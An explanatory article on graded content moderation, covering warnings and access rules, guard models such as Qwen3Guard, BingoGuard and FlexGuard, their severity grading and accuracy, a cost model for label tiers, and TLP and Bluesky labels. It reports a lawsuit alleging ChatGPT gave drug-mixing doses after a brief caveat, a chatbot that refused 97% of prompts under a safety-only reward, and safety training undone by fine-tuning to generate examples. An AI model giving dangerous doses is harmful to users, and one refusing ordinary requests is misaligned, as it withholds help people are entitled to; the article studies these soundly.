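# Graded handling labels in content moderation: ratings, warnings and instructions between allowing and blocking

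## What lies between allowing and blocking

Content moderation means deciding what to do with material that may break a rule or do harm, such as a post, a film, a search result or an AI chatbot's answer. The simplest systems either publish or remove it. Many do something in between. Cinemas sell tickets for some films only to people above a certain age, social networks blur a violent photograph until the viewer clicks to see it, and chatbots end an answer about chest pain with advice to see a doctor. A *graded label* is a mark that places content in one of three or more tiers, each with its own treatment. A *middle tier* is any treatment between plain release and full blocking.

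Internet services have many options between allowing content and blocking it. In *Content Moderation Remedies*, the law professor Goldman (2021) listed about three dozen measures that services have taken against content or accounts that broke their rules, and complained that law and public debate kept focusing on removal. The article opens with a May 2019 video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, slowed down so that she seemed drunk. YouTube removed the video, Twitter left it up, and Facebook left it up but showed anyone about to share it a notice with links to fact-checkers' reports.

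Social media researchers call removal "hard" moderation and everything milder "soft" moderation. *I Won the Election!* (2021) defines soft moderation to include warning labels, reduced visibility, and limits on replying or re-sharing. The term therefore covers measures that work quite differently, such as a line of text and a disabled share button.

### One answer, six treatments

In May 2026, a year after Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, died of an overdose, his mother sued OpenAI over what ChatGPT had told him about drugs. The complaint alleges that on the day of the overdose ChatGPT recommended mixing Xanax, a prescription sedative, with kratom, a plant-based painkiller sold in many American smoke shops, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). Gizmodo reported that toxicologists later concluded that the combination of kratom,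 Xanax and alcohol had probably caused his breathing to fail. OpenAI denies wrongdoing.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether he can combine two drugs, and the model drafts a reply that mentions a risk and then gives doses. The company that runs the chatbot can do at least six things with the draft.

| Treatment | What the user meets | Who must act for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The draft as written | Nobody |
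| Sensitivity warning | "This answer may be upsetting or misleading", then the draft | The user, who has to guess what the trouble is |
| Content description | "Contains amounts for combining kratom and Xanax", then the draft | The user, or software that filters on the description |
| Handling instruction | "Speak to a pharmacist before acting on this, and do not forward it", then the draft | The user, and the pharmacist |
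| Access rule | The draft if he passes a check, for instance as a verified clinician; otherwise nothing | An intermediary or its software, which has to run the check |
| Blocking | A refusal | The software, which has to recognise the draft as dangerous |

A *sensitivity warning* only alerts people that content may disturb, offend or mislead them. A *content description* lists what the content contains and gives no advice. A *handling instruction* tells the recipient what to do with the content, such as whom to consult or whom to keep it from. An *access rule* is a restriction attached to a label and enforced by someone other than the recipient. The first three are text labels, which leave the content available whatever the user decides. An access rule applies without the user's consent, and it depends heavily on the honesty and diligence of whoever runs the check.

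Real labels often mix these types. Charles, Hare-Duke and colleagues (2022), in *Typology of content warnings and trigger warnings*, point out that a trigger warning typically both warns about the material and characterises it. Warnings in arts spaces tend to be informative, to let visitors choose, while warnings in health settings contain less, to avoid setting off the reaction they are meant to prevent. Charles and colleagues sorted content warnings into 14 categories, from violence to flashing lights, and left out product-safety labels such as "Keep out of reach of children". The drug answer is hard to place on either side of that boundary, because it is text, like a novel or a news story, but the danger lies in what a reader might swallow afterwards.

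Warnings also vary in placement. Goldman distinguishes an interstitial warning, which readers see before the content, from a warning legend on the same screen, such as TikTok's notice on stunt videos that the action "could result in serious injury". Goldman also lists counterspeech, which places other information or another point of view next to the content. In quarantine, a stricter form of interstitial, users see a warning page and must deliberately choose to continue (*SoK*, 2022).

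Nelson seems to have received more than one of the six treatments. Fox News reported that when he first asked how much kratom would produce a strong high, ChatGPT told him it could not give guidance on substance use and directed him elsewhere, which is blocking. Later, when he felt sick after taking kratom and asked about adding Xanax, the chatbot allegedly said the combination "could be risky" and then supplied doses, according to Boing Boing's *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT advised drug combos that killed a college student* (2026). If the complaint is accurate, the second answer was a release with a minimal sensitivity warning.

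AI companies now apply access rules to entire models. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would widen access to Claude Mythos 5, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, through a trusted access program. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), OpenAI was already reserving unrestricted use of its own cyber-capable models for vetted security researchers and for government and corporate partners. Claude Fable 5, the public sister model, is handled differently. *Behold Mythos!* describes how classifiers flag prompts about subjects such as biology or cybersecurity, and Fable 5 then either refuses or passes the prompt to an older, less capable model and tells the user about the switch. This arrangement fits none of the six rows neatly, because when a prompt is passed on, the user gets an answer and a notice, but the stronger model writes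 no answer that could be labelled.

### Five outcomes that are easy to confuse

Whether a label works depends on what it is meant to change, and researchers measure at least five outcomes. *Exposure* is whether people see the content. *Distress* is how they feel before, during or after seeing it. *Belief* is whether they think it is true. *Sharing* is whether they pass it on, and *acting* is whether they do what it describes or recommends.

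For the drug answer, the most important outcome is whether the user acts on it. For the Pelosi video, it was whether people believed and shared it, since watching it could do little physical harm. For a photograph of a corpse, it is mostly exposure and distress. A label can succeed on one of these outcomes and fail on another. A user may believe a warning and take the drugs anyway because he has weighed the risk and accepted it. Someone may share a false story without believing it, in order to mock it. A trigger warning could itself distress a reader who then skips the passage.

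Blocking an answer completely prevents anyone from being upset by it, believing it, forwarding it or following it, at least from that source. Partly reducing exposure does not necessarily reduce harm, because the people turned away may not be the ones at risk. Suppose that 100 people ask about kratom and Xanax, and that five of them would take a dangerous amount because of the answer. If a warning turns 60 people away but those five read on, it prevents no overdoses. This is likely enough when the five are the people most determined to take the drugs. A label that turned away only those five would reduce exposure by just 5% but prevent all of the harm.

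Researchers also measure the five outcomes in different ways. Platform logs record clicks and reposts, but researchers usually need questionnaires to measure distress and belief, and people consider a headline more carefully when answering questions about it than in ordinary reading. Actions are the hardest to observe because they tend to happen away from the screen. A chatbot company, for example, cannot see what its users ingest. Researchers therefore tend to rely on what people say they would do, which is weaker evidence than what they do.

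### The argument over middle tiers

Defenders of middle tiers start with the harm that blocking does. The person asking about kratom and Xanax may be a nurse, a parent who has found both in a teenager's room, or someone who took them an hour ago and needs to know whether to call an ambulance. A refusal would leave all of them without the information they need. On social platforms, Goldman argues, removing a post breaks links, cuts replies off from what they were answering, and erases the record of what happened, including evidence of abuse that some victims would rather keep. For chatbots, Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025) argue in *BingoGuard* that a single line between safe and unsafe cannot suit platforms with different users, so some platforms will filter too much and others too little.

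Respect for users' choice is a separate argument for labels, and it would hold even if blocking prevented no valuable uses of the content. Princeton CITP's *Choosing Between Content Moderation Interventions* lists among Goldman's principles that remedies should be proportionate and should let users decide for themselves. Users need information to choose well, so a good label serves them better than either blocking the content or releasing it without a label. Supporters of content warnings say people can use them to avoid material they do not want to see or to prepare for material they do. Goldman also hopes that services that remove less will face fewer accusations of censorship.

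The most obvious objection is that people ignore labels. A text label leaves the final decision to the recipient, who may have come for the very thing it warns about. Repetition makes this worse if readers learn to skip a sentence they see under every medical answer.

Labels may also backfire. The *forbidden-fruit effect* is a rise in interest that comes from marking content as restricted or dangerous. *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024) relays a related claim that Twitter posts with warnings draw extra engagement from users who want to debunk them. It also relays the claim that unmarked posts may look more credible once others carry warnings, which is usually called the *implied truth effect*.

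Another concern is that a company may use a middle tier to avoid making a decision. If it cannot settle whether the drug answer is safe, it can release the answer with a sentence attached and point to that sentence afterwards. According to Android Authority's *OpenAI faces grim lawsuit over ChatGPT’s alleged role in teen overdose*, OpenAI responded to the Nelson suit in part by saying that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care. Facebook drew heavy criticism on similar grounds for leaving the Pelosi video up. Using a middle tier properly takes a lot of work. Goldman proposes rating the severity of violations from 1 to 100, but a reviewer in Jotwell doubts that it would be easy to place content on such a scale and match it to a remedy.

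Some critics argue instead that warnings are over-protective and keep people from developing resilience, which is a reason to allow the content without a warning.

Much of this disagreement arises because people don't say whether they are comparing labels with unlabelled release or with blocking. Suppose a tenth of the people at risk heed a label. That is an improvement on unlabelled release, provided the label attracts nobody new. Compared with blocking, however, the label lets through nine tenths of the harm, so the case for it depends on the benefit to people with good reasons to see the content, such as the nurse and the parent. Experimenters can test whether people ignore labels or seek them out by showing the same content with and without one. Testing the criticism that labels give companies an easy way to avoid blocking would require evidence of whether those companies would have released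 or blocked the answer if they had no label to use.

### Where a guard model sits

In a film office a committee assigns the grade, while a chatbot usually relies on a *guard model*, a classifier that assesses the prompts or answers of a language model and is often a smaller language model itself. A pre-model guard reads the user's prompt and can block it before the main model runs. A post-model guard reads both the prompt and the finished answer before the answer reaches the user. The post-model guard has more information, and as *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) explains, the same guard may use the answer to detect a problem it missed when it read only the prompt.

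*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), which describes an early guard model from Meta, treats judging a user's question and judging a chatbot's answer as separate tasks. In its example, a user asks a harmless question about how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot gives a harmful answer, suggesting that the user steal one from a zoo. The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the categories at issue, one of which covers help with the illegal use of controlled substances. It has no label for content that should be released with a warning.

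Chatbots display their text as they produce it, which makes it difficult to wait for the finished answer before checking it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) presents a version of Qwen3Guard that checks each token (a word or fragment of a word) as it appears, so that the surrounding system can interrupt the answer partway. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how OpenAI runs its checks in stages. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first pick out anything that might belong to the area, and a slower reasoning model then compares it with a detailed taxonomy to work out how best to respond. In some launches, this slower check used as much as 16% of all the computing power. It sometimes runs while the user is already reading, so the user may see some of the content before it is blocked.

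In a chatbot, either the main model or the software around it can apply a treatment between allowing and blocking. The main model can write a caveat into its own answer, as ChatGPT allegedly did with the words "could be risky". The software can add a notice, demand a check or withhold the text, but it needs a grade from the guard model to do so. Even when a guard model provides more grades, the software may not treat content in more ways. OpenAI lets developers decide what, if anything, to do with the verdicts of its published guard models. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on whom one asks, but its makers reduced the three labels to two when they tested it, counting controversial content as unsafe in a strict mode and as safe in a loose mode.

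## How a grade is assigned, and when a middle tier is worth having

Guard models and human raters usually grade content by *severity level*, a judgment of how harmful it is. To build a grader, developers define the levels, collect examples of each, and train a language model to reproduce the grades. Four systems published since 2024 do this quite differently, and their grades don't all measure the same thing.

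### What the levels measure

The oldest of the four borrows from film and game ratings, among other schemes. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) divides harmful chatbot answers into minor, moderate and severe, according to how far the harm spreads and who has to deal with it. Minor harm is brief and passes without outside help. Moderate harm usually involves breaking the law, can seriously injure an individual, and requires the authorities or a professional to step in. Severe harm often affects whole groups and takes national or international resources to repair. On this scale, an answer that led one person to a fatal overdose would probably count as moderate.

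BingoGuard, the guard model built by Yin and colleagues, has a safe level 0 and four harmful levels above it. If a user asks for help building a bomb, a refusal is level 0, a lecture on the law and history of bombings is level 1, an outline of the process is level 2, a step-by-step guide is level 3, and a guide that also links to suppliers and encourages the reader is level 4. Each of 11 topics has its own rubric. In the privacy rubric, discussing past data breaches is level 1, describing hacking methods in general terms is level 2, giving detailed instructions for spying on someone is level 3, and giving a strategy for breaking into a government computer is level 4.

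The rubrics use seven considerations. One is attitude, so an answer that warns against a harm is rated less severe than one that is neutral or approving. A caveat can therefore lower an answer's severity grade even if no one has shown that it protects readers. The rubrics also suit some dangers better than others. BingoGuard classifies drug use as non-violent illegal activity, where the levels mostly depend on how much an answer helps someone break the law, but the danger of mixing kratom and Xanax is to the person who takes them.

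Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label marks disagreement rather than severity, and people can disagree about a crude joke as easily as about advice on drug doses.

*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced the levels with a risk score from 0 to 100, divided into five bands of about 20 points each. An operator blocks everything at or above a threshold, with suggested values of 20 for a strict policy, 40 for a moderate one and 60 for a loose one. The scoring rubric starts from a base of 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90, depending on the band. It then adds points for risk factors and for the share of the text that deals with the risky theme, and subtracts two for each mitigating factor. Single points mean less than this rubric suggests, because the model can depart from it. In one of the paper's examples, FlexGuard scores a description of torture at 94 by starting from 80, which is not one of the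 rubric's bases.

A single threshold, even a movable one, sorts content into only two groups, so a middle tier needs a second threshold. Ding and colleagues included middle tiers in their instructions to the language model that graded prompts. Under these instructions, the chatbot should answer normally up to 40 points, answer with a warning from 41 to 60, decline and offer a safe alternative from 61 to 80, and simply refuse above 80. But their experiments test only the split between safe and unsafe.

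### Where the graded examples come from

Chatbots trained for safety rarely write harmful answers, so developers have few examples of them. Ji and colleagues therefore used models they had trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. These models answered 44,600 prompts, many of which another model had written in minor, moderate and severe versions. A team of 28 annotators, working with AI, then graded 265,000 question-answer pairs.

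Yin and colleagues created example answers for each severity level separately. They fine-tuned a Llama model on 300 harmful answers, which was enough to undo its safety training, and had it answer about 18,000 harmful prompts. Other chat models rewrote the results to fit each of the four harmful levels. Human annotators kept between 273 and 502 rewrites per level, and the team used these to train specialised generators for each level. The generators wrote candidate answers in bulk, and each answer was given the level of the generator that wrote it. BingoGuard learned to grade severity from 2,600 examples that no person had graded, although people checked all 988 answers in the test set.

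Qwen3Guard's developers had 1.19 million examples, but very few were controversial. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, they split the data in half and trained a strict model and a lenient one on each half by varying the proportion of safe to unsafe examples. (The report is inconsistent about which proportion produced which model.) Each pair of models then labelled the half it had not seen, and the developers marked an example "controversial" if the strict and lenient models disagreed about it. A larger model later cleaned up the labels. The size of the middle tier therefore depends on the proportions the developers chose, and a more extreme pair of models would presumably have disagreed more often.

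For FlexGuard, Ding and colleagues started with two public datasets labeled only safe or unsafe. They had a large language model score every item against the rubric, then rescaled the scores to match the original labels. Safe items went into the range from 0 to 40 and unsafe ones into the range from 40 to 100, so a raw score of 70 became 28 on a safe item and 82 on an unsafe one. Training rewarded FlexGuard for naming the right category of harm and for scoring close to the target. The rescaling removes gross contradictions between the scores and the original labels, but it also fixes 40 as the boundary between safe and unsafe in the old datasets, which is awkward because the score is meant to let operators set their own threshold.

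### How often the grades are right

Developers usually report accuracy as an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that really are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful items that the model flags). The grader that Ji and colleagues trained scored 49 out of 100 on minor harm, 81 on moderate and 67 on severe. Its overall accuracy was 85%, but that figure obscures how unevenly it performed, since it found 85% of the moderate cases but only 47% of the minor and 64% of the severe ones. This pattern would be expected if the model tended to choose the middle tier when unsure, or if it saw mostly moderate cases in training.

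BingoGuard does better, with F1 scores of 73, 79, 82 and 81 on levels 1 to 4. GPT-4o, given five examples, averaged 54. The lowest level also causes trouble when BingoGuard gives a plain verdict of safe or unsafe instead of a severity grade. In that mode it flagged 19% of level-1 answers, 75% of level-2 answers and more than 95% of those above. This is partly deliberate, as Yin and colleagues left level 1 out of the training data for the plain verdict because other benchmarks treat such answers as safe. But an operator who runs the plain check first, and grades only what fails it, will release most level-1 answers without any label, though a mild label might seem most natural for them.

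A model's confidence that an answer is unsafe can't be used as a severity level, because a trivial breach can also get a high probability. Yin and colleagues found that on harmful answers BingoGuard and Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's guard model, both gave "unsafe" an average probability above 0.9 at every severity level.

People also disagree about the levels. When annotators graded 200 of BingoGuard's test answers, their agreement was 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, even though at least five of them had co-written the paper. A measure that penalises near misses less gave 0.67, so many of the disagreements were probably between neighbouring levels. FlexGuard's training data show a similar pattern. The language model that supplied the scores agreed with human annotators on 70% of prompts and 63% of answers before the rescaling, yet its scores put items in much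 the same order as the human grades, with rank correlations above 0.8. Machine and human graders seem to rank severity similarly but differ over where one level ends and the next begins.

That is a serious weakness for a middle tier, which has a boundary on each side. To test how guard models perform when the threshold for harm changes, Ding and colleagues built FlexBench from 2,000 prompts and 2,000 answers. Half of each set is benign, and the rest is divided equally among low, moderate, high and extreme risk. The strict policy counts everything above benign as harmful, the moderate policy counts moderate risk and above, and the loose policy counts only high and extreme risk. The F1 scores on answers need a baseline for comparison, because a system that flagged every answer would score 66.7 under the strict policy.

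| Guard model | Strict policy | Moderate policy | Loose policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging every answer | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3Guard | 69.2 | 81.2 | 79.5 |
| BingoGuard | 74.8 | 78.4 | 76.6 |
| Model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF | 74.5 | 82.0 | 74.2 |
| FlexGuard | 75.8 | 82.7 | 82.4 |

All four models come closest to the baseline under the strict policy, where they must separate benign answers from low-risk ones. FlexGuard has the best score in every column, but it had an advantage because its developers used their own rubric both to score its training data and to label the benchmark.

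FlexBench also allows an indirect check on Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial". In tests by Qwen3Guard's developers, the label mainly added flexibility. On ToxicChat, a benchmark with permissive labels, counting controversial prompts as safe rather than unsafe raised F1 from 71 to 81. On Aegis, which has stricter labels, counting them as unsafe raised F1 from 86 to 91. The headline averages in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* use the better-scoring setting for each benchmark, but an operator would have to choose a setting in advance.

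Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", was much more informative about prompts than about answers. On FlexBench prompts, counting controversial items as harmful raised its F1 score from 58.0 to 82.6 under the strict policy and lowered it from 66.7 to 54.8 under the loose one. This is consistent with controversial prompts mostly carrying low or moderate risk, as a middle label should. For answers, the same change lowered the score even under the strict policy, from 70.6 to 69.0. Flagging extra items lowers F1 only when the share of them that is harmful is less than half the current score, so fewer than about 35% of the answers labeled controversial posed any risk by the rubric of Ding and colleagues.

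All these benchmarks consist mostly of everyday language. General guard models also miss harm in professional jargon. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a request to hide "haircuts", which in finance are reductions in an asset's value to allow for risk.

### The prompt's grade and the answer's

A pre-model guard grades only the prompt. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) tested how well that would work on 1,250 prompt-answer pairs. Annotators wrote the prompts to cover sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm at four severities, from safe to high. GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered them with content filters switched off, and annotators graded prompts and answers independently on the same scale.

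Of the 854 harmful prompts, 763 received an answer less severe than the prompt, often because the model refused or changed the subject. Only 141 of all 1,250 answers were harmful. An operator that labelled every answer to a harmful prompt would have labelled 854 answers, of which 109 (13%) were harmful. It would have missed the other 32 harmful answers, nearly a quarter of the 141, because their prompts were safe. One of those prompts only stated that the thumbscrew was a torture instrument from early modern Europe, and the model replied by describing how the device crushed fingers and broke bones.

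Of the missed answers, 29 were low in severity, three were medium and none was high. The 13% also depends on the chatbot and the mix of prompts. Hu and colleagues designed the mix to cover every severity, and it is very different from ordinary traffic. If a chatbot answered every request as asked, the prompt's severity would be a good guide to the answer's severity. Safety training weakens that link because the worst prompts tend to get refusals, so the prompt's grade is least useful for the safest chatbots.

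Grading answers directly is difficult. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-5 a public rubric from Microsoft and compared its grades with those of the annotators. On prompts, 82% of the items it flagged were harmful and it caught 92% of the harmful ones. On answers, the figures were 23% and 48%. Annotators found a particular kind of harm in an answer 146 times. GPT-5 missed 76 of these and put 20 of the remaining 70, more than a quarter, at the wrong level, 13 of them too low. It therefore missed harm more often than it misjudged the level of harm it caught.

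GPT-5 also raised 233 false alarms. In 143 of them, the answer was safe but contained words associated with harm, as a refusal or a mention of crisis support may do. A chatbot's answer could therefore get a more severe grade because it includes a helpline number. Most of the harm GPT-5 missed was in an educational, fictional or otherwise explanatory setting. Adding a few graded examples to the instructions did not solve the problem.

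In a follow-up test, six other models answered 600 public prompts, and 87% of the harmful prompts received an answer less severe than the prompt, compared with 89% in the main study. But GPT-5 graded the test, so its weakness at grading answers affects this result too.

A severity grade can be correct without predicting harm. Annotators gave one answer about bondage equipment the highest grade for sexual content, although much of it was advice on keeping a partner's airway and circulation clear. A reader who followed that advice would probably be safer than one who had received a refusal. The grade is right for a platform that wants no explicit material, but misleading for one that wants to prevent injuries.

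### When a middle tier pays

Whether a label is worth adding depends on its drawbacks and how much harm it prevents. A simple model makes this trade-off explicit. Let *p* be the probability that a piece of content causes harm if released without a label. For an answer that many people receive, *p* is the share of them who would be harmed. Let *H* be the size of that harm and *B* the loss from blocking content that would have been benign. Let *c* be the net burden of the label, which includes the reader's time and irritation, minus anything the reader gains from being told. The *label effect*, *e*, is the share of expected harm that the label prevents, compared with releasing the content unlabelled.

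The expected cost of each treatment is then:

- allowing: *pH*
- blocking: (1 − *p*)*B*
- labelling: *p*(1 − *e*)*H* + *c*

The model assumes that blocking prevents all the harm, which flatters blocking when people can find the same content elsewhere.

*B* is easy to forget because the people who bear it rarely complain to the safety team. Qwen3Guard's developers showed the effect of leaving it out when they used their guard model to train a small chatbot. When the reward counted only safety, the chatbot's refusal rate rose from 13% to 97% on a test made up mostly of harmful prompts. When the reward also counted helpfulness and penalised refusals, the chatbot refused 5% of the time, and WildGuard, another guard model, still rated 98% of its answers as safe.

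Labelling is cheaper than allowing when *p*(1 − *e*)*H* + *c* is less than *pH*. The label must therefore prevent more expected harm, *peH*, than it costs, *c*. If *e* is positive, that means

*p* > *c*/(*eH*).

Labelling is cheaper than blocking when *p*(1 − *e*)*H* + *c* is less than (1 − *p*)*B*. Collecting the terms in *p* gives

*p* < (*B* − *c*)/(*B* + (1 − *e*)*H*).

The label wins between these two limits. If *c* is positive, the band exists only when the lower limit lies below the upper one. Multiplying out that inequality, the terms containing *ceH* cancel, which leaves *c*(*B* + *H*) < *eBH*, or

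*e* > *c*(1/*B* + 1/*H*).

A more intuitive way to derive the same condition is to start where allowing and blocking have the same expected loss, which is when *p* equals *B*/(*B* + *H*). A third option has its best chance there. The label prevents an expected harm of *eBH*/(*B* + *H*) at that point. If that is less than the loss the label itself causes, the label is not worth using at any value of *p*.

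Take some invented numbers: *H* = 10, *B* = 2 and *c* = 0.2. The break-even label effect is 0.2 × (1/2 + 1/10), or 0.12. A label that prevents a quarter of the harm clears this, and it is the best choice for probabilities between 0.08 and about 0.19. A label that prevents 5% of the harm would beat allowing only above 0.40 and blocking only below about 0.16, so it is never the best choice. With a label effect of 0.25, the costs are:

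| Probability of harm | Allow | Label | Block | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.92 | Allow |
| 0.12 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.76 | Label |
| 0.16 | 1.60 | 1.40 | 1.68 | Label |
| 0.40 | 4.00 | 3.20 | 1.20 | Block |

Correctly labelling an answer inside the band saves much less than wrongly labelling a dangerous one loses. At a probability of 0.16, labelling lowers the expected loss by 0.20 compared with the next-best treatment. If the guard model wrongly sends an answer with a probability of 0.40 to the middle tier, the expected loss is 3.20 instead of 1.20, which cancels the savings from ten answers correctly labelled at 0.16. Labelling an answer with a probability of 0.04, which the operator should have released, adds only 0.10. An operator with an unreliable grader should therefore worry much more about dangerous content ending up in the middle tier than about harmless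 content ending up there.

The band depends on how severe the harm is. If *H* is 100 instead of 10, as it might be when the harm is a death, the break-even label effect falls slightly, to about 0.10. For a label that prevents a quarter of the harm, the band then runs from 0.8% to 2.3%. That label is worthwhile in principle, but the operator would need a guard model that can tell a 1% risk from a 3% risk. If *H* is 1, the break-even effect rises to 0.30 and the same label is never worth adding, because there is too little harm to prevent.

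None of the four grading systems outputs *p*. The levels in PKU-SafeRLHF and BingoGuard are closer to *H*, since they describe how bad the content is, although BingoGuard's rubrics also reflect how usable an answer is. Qwen3Guard's "Controversial" label marks content on which policies differ. FlexGuard's score combines severity, clarity of intent and the amount of risky text. A FlexGuard score of 50 does not mean a 50% chance of harm, and an operator who read it that way would block far too much. To turn any of these grades into a probability, the operator would need to know how often answers with each grade had led to harm, which chatbot companies seldom find out.

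The label effect is easier to study, and experiments on ratings, warnings and disclaimers give some idea of its size. The effect is negative when the forbidden-fruit effect outweighs whatever protection the label gives. With *e* at −0.1 and the other numbers as before, content with a 0.12 probability of harm has an expected loss of 1.20 if allowed and 1.52 if labelled. A label that attracts people and adds a net loss of its own is worse than allowing the content at every probability of harm. It may still look better than blocking for low-risk content, so comparing it only with blocking can make a harmful label seem useful.

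The net cost *c* can also be negative, because some people value being told what they are about to see even if it doesn't change what they do. Suppose the label prevents no harm but is worth 0.2 to the average recipient, so *c* is −0.2. It is then better than plain release at every probability, and better than blocking at probabilities up to about 0.18.

If viewers welcome the label but it also attracts more people to the content, dividing by a negative *e* reverses the first inequality, and *c*/(*eH*) becomes an upper limit. With *c* at −0.2 and *e* at −0.5, the label is the best choice only below a probability of 0.04. Between 0.04 and about 0.17, the operator should release the content without a label, and above that it should block it. The label would then suit only the safest content, where extra viewers do little damage and the information is still welcome.

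## From label to action: sharing rules, software settings and user choice

Once content has a grade, a person or program still has to act on the grade. Cybersecurity teams leave this to whoever receives the information. On the social network Bluesky, the app does it according to each reader's settings, and many other platforms ask users to choose in advance how much to filter.

### The Traffic Light Protocol

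Security teams often hold information that other defenders need and that attackers could exploit, such as the address of a server that intruders are using. If the intruders learn that someone has spotted the server, they can move to another. The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) is a set of labels with which a sender states how far recipients may pass such information on. Its publisher is the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which released the current version, 2.0, in August 2022. Every label is a handling instruction, and FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* gives these rules:

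| Label | Whom the recipient may share it with |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Nobody; in a meeting, the information stays with those present |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's own organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

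"Clients" are those who get cybersecurity services from the organisation, and "community" means the cybersecurity community unless the sender defines it differently. Senders choose a colour based on the damage a leak could do and how many people need the information to act. The colour therefore partly reflects the benefit of sharing, unlike a guard model's severity level.

Suppose a software firm discovers that intruders are getting into water companies through a flaw in its product, and sends a report marked TLP:AMBER to a national agency's security team. The *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022), from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, allows the team to forward the report to a regional government that needs it. But the team should first change the mark to TLP:AMBER+STRICT, because the firm has authorised only the agency to pass the report to clients. The regional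 government can then share the report with its own staff, but has to ask the firm before giving it to the towns it serves.

A water company that got the same AMBER report could show it to a neighbouring water company only if the neighbour was a client with a need to know. It also could not show it to an outside contractor that runs its network security, even if the contractor would have to fix the problem. The firm can prevent this by adding a sentence that permits sharing with security providers, and CISA suggests wording for it. The rules also restrict disclosure more than use. An agency holding an AMBER+STRICT report may use what it learns to protect other organisations, provided it doesn't hand them the document.

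These rules depend mostly on recipients' goodwill. CISA notes that the protocol is "not legally binding" and assumes that sender and recipient have already agreed to protect the information. FIRST's standard makes the sender responsible for ensuring that recipients understand and can follow the label, but it provides for no monitoring or penalties. Recipients presumably comply in part because a sender who discovers a leak can stop sending them reports. That threat should work better among teams that deal with each other regularly than among millions of strangers.

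The main sign that the protocol works is that people keep using it. Security teams had relied on it for nearly two decades when CISA wrote its guide. This suggests that senders find it useful, but it is weak evidence that recipients obey it, since senders may never hear about a leak that does no visible damage. Even if recipients rarely disobey, a leak becomes more likely as their number grows. If each recipient has an independent 1% chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak is about 3% with three recipients and about 40% with 50.

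FIRST designed the protocol to encourage more sharing, so without the AMBER label, a report would often not be shared at all. Even if some recipients ignore the label, sharing the report may still be better than withholding it, as long as the information remains useful after a leak.

### How Bluesky turns a label into a cover

On Bluesky, software does most of what recipients are asked to do under the protocol. The network runs on the AT Protocol, a set of open technical rules that let outsiders operate parts of the service. One part is the labeller, an account that attaches short labels such as "gore" or "spam" to posts and other accounts. Anyone can set one up by publishing a record that lists and defines its labels.

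According to AT Protocol's *Labels*, each label contains the identity of the labeller, the address of the post, the label's name and the time of its creation. It may also specify one version of the post or an expiry date, and the labeller can cancel it later. The instructions for displaying it are in the labeller's published definition, which has three main fields:

- *severity* can be "alert", "inform" or "none", and determines whether readers see a danger notice, a neutral notice or no notice
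- *blurs* can be "content", "media" or "none", and determines whether the app covers the whole post, only its images, or nothing
- *defaultSetting* can be "hide", "warn" or "ignore", and applies to new subscribers until they change it.

"Severity" here only sets the tone of the notice, so it has little to do with the severity levels of guard models. The first two fields allow nine combinations. The documentation suggests a danger notice for both misinformation and harassment, with nothing covered for misinformation and the whole post covered for harassment. A label with "none" in both fields has no visible effect, but can still be used to adjust how prominently posts appear.

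AT Protocol's *Creating a Labeler* defines a label called "spider", with severity "alert", blurs "media" and default "warn". Suppose a gardener posts "Look what was in the shed" with a photograph of a large spider, and an independent labeller marks the post. Ana subscribes to that labeller and has never changed her settings. She sees the gardener's words, a danger notice, and a *content screen* (a cover that the viewer must click to remove) over the photograph. Ben also subscribes but has changed the setting to "hide", so the post does not appear in his feed. If a friend sends him a link to it, he sees the same covered photograph as Ana. If either of them had chosen "ignore" or not subscribed, the photograph would have appeared uncovered.

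Readers can't adjust every label, and some labels work as access rules. Bluesky's "!hide" label filters a post from listings and puts a warning over it that nobody can click through. Pornography stays hidden unless the reader is an adult and has enabled adult content. Bluesky also runs labellers for particular countries to meet legal demands, and users there cannot change those labellers' settings.

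Access rules of this kind depend on the app. The digital rights group EFF notes that users of the official app cannot fully opt out of Bluesky's defaults, while developers of other apps can set their own rules. One label makes a post inaccessible to logged-out users, but only in apps that enforce it. Bluesky can also filter content out of the data it supplies to apps, which is much closer to blocking.

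Bluesky admitted independent labellers in March 2024. *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024) found that 62 accounts had declared themselves labellers by 1 May, and that community labellers had issued over a million labels in April, 89% of the total. These figures don't show how many people saw the labels, because readers have to subscribe to a labeller first, and each can add only nine to Bluesky's own. For example, Blacksky runs a moderation service to reduce the harm that Black users experience on the network, but people must subscribe to it unless they use Blacksky's own web app.

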